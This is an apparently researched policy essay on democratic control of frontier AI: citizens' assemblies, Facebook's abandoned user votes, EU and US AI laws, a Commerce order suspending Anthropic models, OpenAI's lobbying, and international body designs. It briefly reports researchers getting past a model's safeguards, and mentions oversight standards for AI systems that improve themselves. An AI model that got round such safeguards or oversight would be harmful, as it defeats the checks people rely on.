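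In Belgium, panel members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. Yet the panel warned in its report that AI would probably change the jobs of about 60% of workers and eliminate 7% of jobs. Members may have concluded that governments could manage the change, or they may have come to view AI more favourably after spending three weekends with people who work with it. The organisers did not survey a comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much taking part changed members' views.

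Meta's forum had a comparison group of 1,108 people who answered the same surveys without joining the discussions. Researchers can subtract this group's change from the participants' change to remove the effect of news events that both groups saw. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 points in each country. Participants also became more aware of some of AI's faults. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points.

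The better reply to the objection is that members don't need to be experts if engineers estimate the risks and citizens judge which ones are worth accepting. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that supporters need to look closely at where assemblies are particularly well suited, not just believe in deliberative democracy. The Belgian citizens recognised some of their own limits when they wrote that they had not reached a fully developed view on economics and asked for a separate panel on it.

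Whoever teaches the members can influence them, which is a harder problem. Meta chose the four countries, and by the end of its forum the share of participants who had used a chatbot had risen by 7 to 12 percentage points. Some of that rise was surely due to curiosity, but it is awkward for a company that sells AI. Belgium let its members choose their own themes, but someone from Microsoft sat on the oversight committee. An AI company that wanted a credible verdict on its plans could hand the whole process to an independent body and let the company's critics choose half the speakers.

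Organisers could also test for bias by running two assemblies on the same question with different teachers. If each had 100 randomly chosen members and opinion was evenly split, their results could differ by up to 14 points through chance alone, so only a larger gap would suggest that the teaching had influenced members.

### Ireland and France

Ireland is the best-known case of citizens' assemblies leading to binding decisions. A convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair recommended same-sex marriage in 2013, and voters approved it in a referendum two years later, with 62% in favour. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a judge considered the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. In 2017, 64% of the members who voted recommended allowing abortion for any reason. After a parliamentary committee studied the assembly's report, 66% of voters chose to remove the ban in 2018, on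 a turnout of 64%.

The assemblies could only advise. The referendums were binding because Ireland can change its constitution only by popular vote, so people who had taken no part in an assembly could reject its advice. In March 2024, voters heavily defeated two amendments, on the family and on care, that had originated in another assembly, though the government had changed the wording. Politicians also decided which recommendations went to a referendum. The first convention recommended lowering the voting age to 16, but no referendum on that followed.

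France tried something more ambitious in 2019, when President Emmanuel Macron convened 150 citizens to find fair ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. He promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly by regulation. The citizens produced 149 proposals. Macron rejected three, including a tax on large dividends, and ministers and parliament weakened many others. For example, the citizens wanted to ban domestic flights on routes where a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half. A planned referendum on putting climate protection in the constitution never took place, because the two houses of parliament couldn't agree on a text. When the citizens met again to grade the government's treatment of their proposals, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of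 10.

Some of this was reasonable, because an elected parliament has a better claim to make law than 150 people picked by lottery, and no government could have adopted all 149 measures unchanged. The mistake was promising to do so. The Irish assemblies had a narrower task, and the legal route to a decision was in place before they met. An assembly on AI would probably do better if it had one question to answer, such as whether a developer may train a system that its own staff cannot monitor, and if the next step were settled in advance.

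### Facebook's votes

After a dispute over its terms in 2009, Facebook let users vote on changes to them. A proposed change went to a vote if it drew enough comments, and the result was binding if more than 30% of users took part. This was close to Level 4 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, where a process starts automatically and its result is binding. It is probably the closest any large technology company has come to sharing power with its users through votes.

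In the first vote, in April 2009, only 0.32% of roughly 200 million users took part, and about three-quarters of them preferred the new documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). Facebook said it would ignore the 30% threshold and treat the result as valid, which required no concession because the voters had chosen what the company wanted. IT Pro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reports that Facebook also said it would lower the threshold, and that researchers called the vote "democracy theatre".

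The threshold was still 30% in November 2012, when Facebook proposed to abolish the voting system and combine users' data with data from Instagram, which it had just bought. More than 20,000 comments triggered a vote, according to The Daily Dot. Over seven days in December, 668,872 people voted, and 589,141 of them (88%) wanted to keep the old documents. In *Our Site Governance Vote*, Schrage (2012) wrote for Facebook that less than 1% of its more than one billion users had participated, which made the result advisory. The share was about 0.07%, and a binding result would have needed roughly 450 times as many voters. Facebook adopted the changes, and users have not had a vote since.

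The company explained that the system rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality, according to AFP's *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012). This was a reasonable objection, since a campaign group could trigger a vote by getting its supporters to post. It was also fair to doubt that the one user in 1,500 who voted could speak for the rest, since those voters were probably the angriest users. But the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argued that the threshold and the one-week window were difficult to meet, as eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper* reports. National elections reach high turnouts after months of campaigning on subjects people care about, whereas Facebook gave its users a week to compare two long legal documents.

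A turnout threshold also favors whoever benefits from a failed vote. Users who agreed with Facebook helped it more by abstaining than by voting. Facebook could have put the same question to 1,000 randomly chosen users, paid them to study it and promised to follow a clear majority. Low turnout would then have mattered much less, though the company would still have had to persuade those selected to take part.

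The most important lesson for AI is that it matters who controls the rules of the vote. Facebook had promised to follow its users' votes under certain conditions, but it kept the power to end the system, and did so even though nearly nine in ten of those who voted objected.

### What an elected board for AGI would need

The world board that Altman mentioned in 2016 would be far harder to organise than a user vote. It would need a list of eligible voters. ChatGPT accounts would be a poor basis for one, because people can open several and those who don't use ChatGPT would have no vote. Governments keep electoral rolls, but their quality varies and some countries have no reliable roll. World, an identity project that Altman co-founded, scans people's irises to show that each account belongs to a different person. Using it might prevent double voting, but a company linked to Altman would then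 decide who could vote for the people overseeing him.

India's 2024 election had about 970 million eligible voters and took six weeks. A world election would have roughly six times as many voters and would need constituencies. With 20 seats of equal population, each member would represent about 400 million people. India would have three or four seats, and the United States slightly less than one. With one seat per country, Tuvalu's 10,000 or so inhabitants would have as much say as all of India. The European Parliament compromises by giving Malta 6 seats and Germany 96, so a Maltese citizen has about nine times the representation of a German. A world board with a few dozen members could not favor small countries that much, and a board large enough to do so would be unmanageable.

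Elections would need a route onto the ballot that OpenAI did not control. They would also need limits on campaign spending, since AI companies and governments would both have strong reasons to buy influence. Few voters would know anything about a candidate in a constituency of 400 million. Parties could help by running candidates on recognisable programmes, such as slower development or cheaper access.

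The count would need observers in every country, records that allow a recount, and a tribunal to settle disputes. Online voting would be cheaper, but most voters could not check it themselves, and AI systems that are good at finding security flaws make it riskier.

OpenAI would also need a legal duty to follow the public's decisions. Delaware law allows a nonprofit to have members who elect its directors, so the OpenAI Foundation, whose board now fills its own seats, could in principle make the world's elected representatives its members. It would also have to give up the power to reverse this change without their consent, or it could end the arrangement as Facebook ended its user votes. Even then, staff and investors could resist the board, as they did when the directors dismissed Altman, and the board would have no authority over OpenAI's competitors.

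People under authoritarian rule are the hardest to include. China has about a sixth of the world's population, and nobody there could campaign freely for a candidate the government disliked. If the government chose the members, they would represent the government. Emigrants could vote instead, but they differ from the people who stayed, and a secret online poll could put participants in danger. Leaving the seats empty is probably the least bad option, because nobody could then mistake a government's choice for its people's. People in these countries have no say over OpenAI now, so a board elected by part of the world would not reduce their influence, as long as it didn't claim to speak for everyone.

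A global assembly would avoid campaigns, candidates and most of the vote counting. A proposal in Fortune (2023) would have one agree on the limits of AI and a universal bill of rights, while local assemblies worked out policies for their own countries. *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (Davies, 2024) mentions a project to study the options. The Living Library lists several of these options, including linked discussions around the world and adding AI to the agenda of assemblies on other subjects. The Global Dialogues resemble the linked discussions, but nobody seems to have given any such body power over an AI company.

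An assembly's members could still face pressure from their governments, and they would have less authority than elected representatives because voters could neither elect nor remove them. An assembly of 1,000 could study a question and write the options, and an elected board, or eventually the voters, could then choose between them.

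## Legislatures and regulators

Elected government is the one form of public participation that can already bind AI developers, because a parliament can pass a law and fine companies that break it, while a citizens' assembly depends on others to carry out its advice. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable models since 2024. These laws mostly require developers to write safety rules, follow them and report problems. None requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model, and only the EU's clearly gives a regulator the power to take one off the market.

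### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

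These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer if it refuses. These powers give the Commission a say over release, access and, within Europe, when to stop selling a model. It can't halt a training run in Texas, although it may learn of one through the early notice.

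Europeans elect the parliament that negotiated the EU's AI Act with their national governments. Many of the details came later, in a code of practice that independent experts drafted with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups. The Commission also collected about 430 written submissions. The process was unusually open for technical rules, but developers had their own meetings with the drafters, and few ordinary citizens have time to comment on successive drafts. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI (2026) claims in its public policy agenda to have been the first American company to sign, while Meta refused.

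### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, requires certain frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Under the EU's rules, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would risk a fine of up to $600 million. California would have to prove at least 600 violations to seek that much.

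The developer writes its own framework. California can penalise it for breaking its promises but can't order it to make stricter ones, so the company still decides how much risk to accept. The public had some influence on the law through an expert group that Newsom appointed after he vetoed an earlier bill. The group published a draft report and took comments on it, and the legislature started largely from the group's work.

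New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally passed a tougher bill, which barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before the law took effect, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

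Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. The law adds independent verification of key disclosures to the approach taken by California and New York, according to *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). Chris Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and the company supports all three laws. Auditors could catch a developer that misdescribes its safety work, but a developer whose own framework allowed it to release a dangerous model could do so and still pass the audit.

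On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate the auditors. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to register with the California Government Operations Agency. SB 813 sets up a voluntary tier of auditors with state credentials. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, though having one may reduce the developer's legal liability if its AI causes harm. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the system at the developer in the past 12 months.

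Most people take part in lawmaking through organisations and representatives, as SB 813 shows. The bill's source was Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813*. Senators passed it by 31 votes to 7, and an Assembly committee heard it in July, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it feared California would end up with its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. Anyone can write to a legislator, but trade associations and well-funded nonprofits employ staff to do so.

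| Law | Decision it mainly affects | Can a public body stop a training run or a release? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose rules | Release and access | A release within the EU, but not training |
| SB 53 (California) | Release, through disclosure | No |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | None directly; they govern auditors | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Release, through disclosure | No |
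| SB 315 (Illinois) | Release, through disclosure and audits | No |

California may go further. Nine days after signing the audit laws, Newsom ordered officials to bring forward some of the laws' deadlines by about a year and convened experts to suggest stronger rules. According to Mondaq, the order raises the possibility of auditors inside frontier companies and a "kill switch" that the government would verify. A switch would matter most if the state could decide when to use it, rather than only check that the company was able to stop.

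### Congress, the president and state laws

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a comparable national law. Much of the federal effort had gone into overriding state laws, known as preemption. In 2025, Republicans tried to put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A second attempt to attach preemption to an unrelated bill also failed. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports that supporters then hoped to add it to a package on children's online safety.

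President Trump also tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025, he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal regulation overrides some state AI laws where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. But lawsuits can put pressure on a state even without a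 ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were suing over it, though it is hard to tell how much the suits contributed.

There is a reasonable case for one national set of AI rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that states could define AI products differently and that the confusion would hurt small companies most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A federal law would also let people in Ohio help choose rules that Californians now largely set for them. But if Congress overrode state laws without replacing them, American voters would have less say over AI than they have now.

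In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In return, large developers would have faced audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A single violation that lasted a year could have cost $365 million, far more than under California's law. In July, they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding new requirements for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting.

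The November elections then gave the public a chance to influence the outcome. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Voters who worry about electricity bills and voters who worry about superintelligence could both have given that answer, so it offers legislators only vague guidance. Two weeks later, Trahan released a plan under which stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte has not yet agreed to it. Trump could also veto any bill, and the Democrats' majorities of at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate fall short of the two-thirds they would need to override him. He has ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

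### The order against Anthropic

The US government has nevertheless shown that it can cut off public access to a model within hours. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't separate its foreign users from the rest at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

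Commerce used its power over exports of sensitive technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, and that since 2009 it had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not have it. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

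The reported reason for the order was that researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards and could use the model to find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Outsiders could not judge who was right, because the government did not publish the order or its evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic, which had clashed with the Department of War in February. On 26 June, Commerce let some trusted organisations use Mythos again, and four days later it withdrew the order completely.

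The executive branch took over one of the six decisions, the one on access, for 18 days, but the public took over none. The order had some democratic authority, because Trump had won an election and appointed the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. But no legislature had debated whether officials should be able to withdraw an AI model, or on what evidence. Users had no hearing before the order, and voters could not read it afterwards.

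The best argument for leaving such a power with the executive is that it can act quickly. If the security risk had been as bad as officials feared, a month of hearings would have taken too long. A legislature can allow for this by setting the conditions in advance, permitting an emergency order, and requiring officials to justify it in public or before a judge within days. Anthropic asked for something similar even as it protested, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

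The executive branch has also influenced releases without issuing an order. OpenAI agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 models first to government-approved partners, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Around the same time, the public was losing information about AI companies' models. Officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

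### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, a few days after AI companies signed the voluntary White House accord, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force is charged with considering whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

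Trump said the group would coordinate the government's engagement with "Consumers, Public Interest Groups, Religious Organizations" and companies, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. On Arnstein's ladder this would be consultation at most. Officials lead the group, and its outside participants include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's previous AI adviser. Trump's announcement didn't give it authority over any company. Trahan objected that it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. A task force can't make incident reporting compulsory, but a well-argued report might persuade Congress to do so.

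### OpenAI's principle and its lobbying

OpenAI wrote in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a plan for federal law published on 2 June 2026, that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. Its conduct when governments have tried to do this has been mixed and has changed a good deal.

The first big test was California's SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required safety protocols before release, outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections. In a letter to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that such rules should come from the federal government (OpenAI, 2024). He wrote that biological and nuclear threats were matters for federal agencies, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers and companies might leave California.

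Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was a little harsh, because Kwon did object to giving national security duties to the state's attorney general and a new state board. But he did not argue that the safety requirements were wrong in themselves. The federal bills he said OpenAI supported covered a safety institute, research resources and education, and none was a substitute for SB 1047's duties on developers. Newsom vetoed the bill, saying it applied strict standards based on a model's size without enough regard to whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting.

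By 2026, OpenAI was itself proposing audits and incident reporting, and a critic writing for Tech Policy Press compared its new proposals with the bill it had helped defeat. The critic acknowledged that, on a sympathetic reading, OpenAI had mainly objected to a state making the rules. OpenAI has since dropped much of that objection and now supports "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws and Congress later adopts them for the whole country. It still wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks once a federal law is in place, and Lehane wrote in July that states should not conduct highly technical reviews or manage major national security risks.

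The June plan would make CAISI's tests compulsory for the most capable models before public release. But OpenAI wrote that the office's job should be to recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded, which is more than it must do now. The plan has "democratic governance" in its title, but it would leave the release decision with the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line critique, treats CAISI's lack of power to block a release as the central question.

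OpenAI argued on practical grounds that a new office must build up its expertise before taking on more powers, and that safety testing shouldn't depend on a single gatekeeper. Both points are sensible for the first year or two, but neither is a reason to withhold the power permanently, and OpenAI did not say when the office might be ready for it.

Political money has caused more trouble for the company. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. The group started in August 2025 and aimed to repeat the success of a similar group for the cryptocurrency industry, which had helped unseat a senator critical of that industry, according to Fortune (2025). Leading the Future spent millions opposing Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, and joined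 a $10 million campaign for federal preemption.

OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) said that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity, that the company had never donated to a super PAC or a candidate, and that it did not direct Leading the Future. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* found this account incomplete. Lehane had advised on setting up the group, and the head of an affiliated organisation had described OpenAI in a text message as one of his funders and said that the corporate funders "all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had provided money. The text message is the only evidence of a corporate donation, but Lehane's early role is undisputed. Legislators could also hardly be expected to ignore that OpenAI's president was paying to defeat one of their colleagues.

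OpenAI's employees have pushed in the other direction. They gave about $220,000 directly to Bores, Wiener and another candidate, Manny Rutinel, according to Inc. (2026). Guardrails, a group on their side of the debate, had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, compared with nearly $76 million for Leading the Future. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours stronger rules, on condition that the money went to public education. OpenAI's employees may have had more effect inside the company. They pressed Lehane at a tense meeting in May, and around that time OpenAI stopped supporting an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, and backed SB 315 instead.

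OpenAI went further on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills, including SB 813 and AB 1405. He wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some of the bills because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsement came too late to win them any votes, and Newsom signed the two audit bills that same day. OpenAI also gave up little by endorsing those two, since neither requires it to hire an auditor.

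Lehane's call for national rules went beyond testing models before release. He wanted governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop. But he referred to the June plan for details and didn't say whether a regulator could enforce a stop. A better test of OpenAI's principle will be how it lobbies next year if Congress considers giving an agency that power.

### Why passing a law is not enough

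Lawmaking is slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. AB 1405's original deadline for registering auditors was January 2029. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposed a three-year freeze on state laws because "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Legislatures can keep up better by setting the goals and letting a regulator update the details, as the EU does with its computing threshold. However, this leaves more of the decisions to unelected officials.

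Governments also depend on the companies for expertise. OpenAI wrote in June that policymakers have limited visibility into how far AI is speeding up its own development. Clayton has pointed to financial regulators that worked out risk models with the industry. Such cooperation is often the only way to get good information, but it can go badly. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, which later crashed twice, killing 346 people. The House draft would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, a large sum for a small office but a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer spends. A regulator that can refuse a release needs to understand less than one that must prove a violation, because it can require the company to supply the proof.

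The hardest limit is geographical, because about 96% of people live outside the United States and can't vote for its Congress or California's legislature. The June order, for example, was aimed at foreign nationals, who had no representative to complain to. Europeans have more influence than most, because American developers want to sell to 450 million people and must accept EU rules to do so. A small or poor country has no such leverage. If it passed a strict law, a developer could stop offering its models there, and the country's people would still be affected by whatever the developer built.

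## International bodies

National laws mostly reach foreign developers through the market, and few countries have a market large enough to influence them. An international body could give people in other countries some say over AGI, at least through their governments. No such body has power over an AI company yet, but politicians and companies have suggested four main designs. Proposals for AI rarely include a voting rule, so the table gives the voting rules of existing organisations.

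| Design | Members | Voting | What it could do | Countries without frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectorate, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | About 180 states | One vote each in a yearly conference; a 35-seat board takes most of the main decisions | Inspect developers and perhaps restrict releases | They can vote, but the most advanced countries have near-permanent board seats |
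| Joint laboratory, like CERN, the physics centre near Geneva | About 25 states, which pay according to national income | One vote each, usually with a simple majority | Train models itself and supply them to members | Members if they can pay, and customers at best if they can't |
| Standards forum, like those for aviation and finance | 193 states in aviation, 25 jurisdictions in finance | Two-thirds of a 36-state council in aviation, consensus in finance | Write standards for governments to adopt | Members in aviation, mostly absent in finance |
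| UN dialogue with a scientific panel | All 193 UN members, plus 40 experts | No votes that bind anyone | Publish evidence and bring governments together | The same formal standing as everyone else |

### What each design could do

The IAEA checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Countries declare what they have, and inspectors count it, take samples, and install seals and cameras. If a country breaks its agreement, the board can report it to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto. The agency cannot shut down a reactor itself. OpenAI's 2023 proposal would have let an AI authority restrict how widely a company deployed a model, so on paper that authority would have had more power than the IAEA.

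The IAEA had an easier political task in one respect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, and they choose which of their own sites to open to inspectors. An AI inspectorate that made this exception for the leading countries would miss most of the companies that matter. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that some experts find the nuclear comparison an important aid to understanding competition over AI, while others think it distracts from what is new about the technology. Several nuclear arms treaties had also collapsed by 2024, so the record of arms control is mixed.

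CERN's members share the cost of particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. In an AI version, the leading developers would merge or work under one organisation, giving them much less reason to race each other. Member states could vote on what to train and release because the laboratory would belong to them. But the laboratory would concentrate a great deal of power, and no rival could make up for its mistakes. CERN's founding treaty requires it to publish its results, but an AI laboratory could hardly publish the weights of a dangerous model. Countries outside the laboratory would therefore benefit less from it than physicists outside CERN benefit from CERN's work.

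A standards forum can have influence without inspecting every company. The International Civil Aviation Organization writes safety standards, and countries must notify it when they do not follow one. Other countries can then restrict those countries' airlines. An AI model can reach foreign users over the internet without the permission a plane needs to land, so governments would have to create the pressure themselves, for example by barring non-compliant models from sale or from government contracts.

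The UN has the widest membership of these bodies but the least power over developers. In 2025, the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise research without prescribing policy. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet with companies, researchers and others. The panel could still be useful to countries without an AI safety institute, because they would otherwise have to rely on what developers tell them.

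### A pause under three voting rules

Suppose an international body has five members, and three of them want it to order a pause in training. The figures are invented, but the population shares are close to those of the United States, China, India, the EU and the rest of the world.

| Member | Share of population | Share of compute | Vote on the pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4% | 70% | No |
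| B | 17% | 15% | No |
| C | 18% | 3% | Yes |
| D | 6% | 7% | Yes |
| E | 55% | 5% | Yes |

If each member has one vote, the pause passes by three to two. It also passes if votes are allocated by population, because C, D and E have 79% of the people. It fails if votes are allocated by compute, because those three have 15% of the compute. The members' opinions are the same in each case, so whoever writes the voting rule effectively decides the result.

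Weighted votes can also leave one member in charge. Under a simple majority, A would win every vote alone if votes were weighted by compute, and E would if they were weighted by population. With a two-thirds threshold, E would need B or C to win a vote weighted by population, but A could still decide every vote weighted by compute.

The EU's Council handles a similar problem with a double majority. Most of its laws need the support of 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The pause would also pass under that rule. No member could pass anything alone, though E could block any proposal.

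The outcome also depends on what happens when a vote fails. If four of the five members must vote to stop training, C, D and E cannot impose a pause. If four must vote to allow it, A and B cannot get permission. Requiring broad agreement therefore favours developers in the first case and caution in the second.

Even a fair vote would not make A obey. A could leave the body, and because it has 70% of the world's compute, a pause without it would cover less than a third of capacity. This is the best argument for giving extra votes to countries with a lot of compute, since they have to carry out the decision. But if they get a majority, the others can do little more than advise them. The IAEA compromises by reserving some board seats for the most advanced countries without giving them a majority. An AI body could do the same, perhaps with a rule that no single country can block an inspection.

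The example also treats E, the rest of the world, as one member, although it consists of more than 160 countries with different interests. If each had a vote, as in the UN General Assembly, they could easily outvote the other four. If they had to share one seat, somebody would need to decide how to cast its vote. In either case governments would be voting, including many unelected ones, so "79% of the population" would not mean that 79% of people supported a pause.

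### OpenAI's proposals since 2023

In a May 2023 OpenAI post, Altman and his co-founders proposed an international authority that could inspect developers, require audits and restrict deployment. They also suggested two ways to coordinate the leading projects. Governments could set up a single project that many existing ones would join, or everyone could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year, with the authority backing the limit. Projects below a high capability threshold would need neither licences nor audits. OpenAI considered the systems of 2023 to be below that threshold, so the authority would have placed very little burden on the company at the time.

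Altman returned to the idea at a summit in India in February 2026. He said the world may need "something like the IAEA", and wanted it above all to be able to respond quickly, according to Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence*. He also said that early versions of superintelligence, the kind of system the 2023 authority was supposed to control, might be only a couple of years away.

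In the *Financial Times* on 1 July, Altman proposed a US-led forum in which government representatives, independent technical experts and others would set standards and assess capabilities and risks. SiliconANGLE reports that the forum would also make AI available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Altman thought it could govern the labs and protect them from commercial pressure to race. The forum's power would come mainly from controlling access, so it could pressure a country that wanted American models. Its power over an American developer that broke the rules is less clear, since the developer already has the model. That week, analysts at the Brookings Institution argued that the G7 countries should accept the industry's offer to help set standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

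OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 21 September in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It asked the United States to lead work on technical standards, particularly for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, describes three things the standards could cover:

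- how to measure progress towards self-improvement, including how much of a company's research AI does on its own;
- human oversight, including which automated research should trigger an immediate human review;
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and national industry bodies would run the process, building on AI safety institutes in ten other countries. NDTV Profit adds that OpenAI also wanted secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to share information on new vulnerabilities. Agreeing on these things is useful because an incident report from Japan gives Kenya limited help if the two countries define "serious" differently.

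OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to put them into law. An international body could therefore define a dangerous level of automated research without being able to stop a company that reached it.

Three weeks later, Altman discussed more drastic arrangements with OpenAI's staff. The public knows about the talk only second-hand, from people who described it to The Information, which published its report on 19 October. He set out three ways the race to superintelligence might end:

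1. *An inspectorate like the IAEA.* It would audit the most powerful systems before release and monitor the world's use of compute, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026).
2. *A joint laboratory.* Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had suggested a CERN for AI. Correio do Estado (2026), a Brazilian newspaper, reports that the laboratory could provide models to participating countries.
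3. *A single dominant company.* One developer would build AI that improves itself, become overwhelmingly rich and cut its rivals off from computing power. Altman described this as melting everyone else's GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models.

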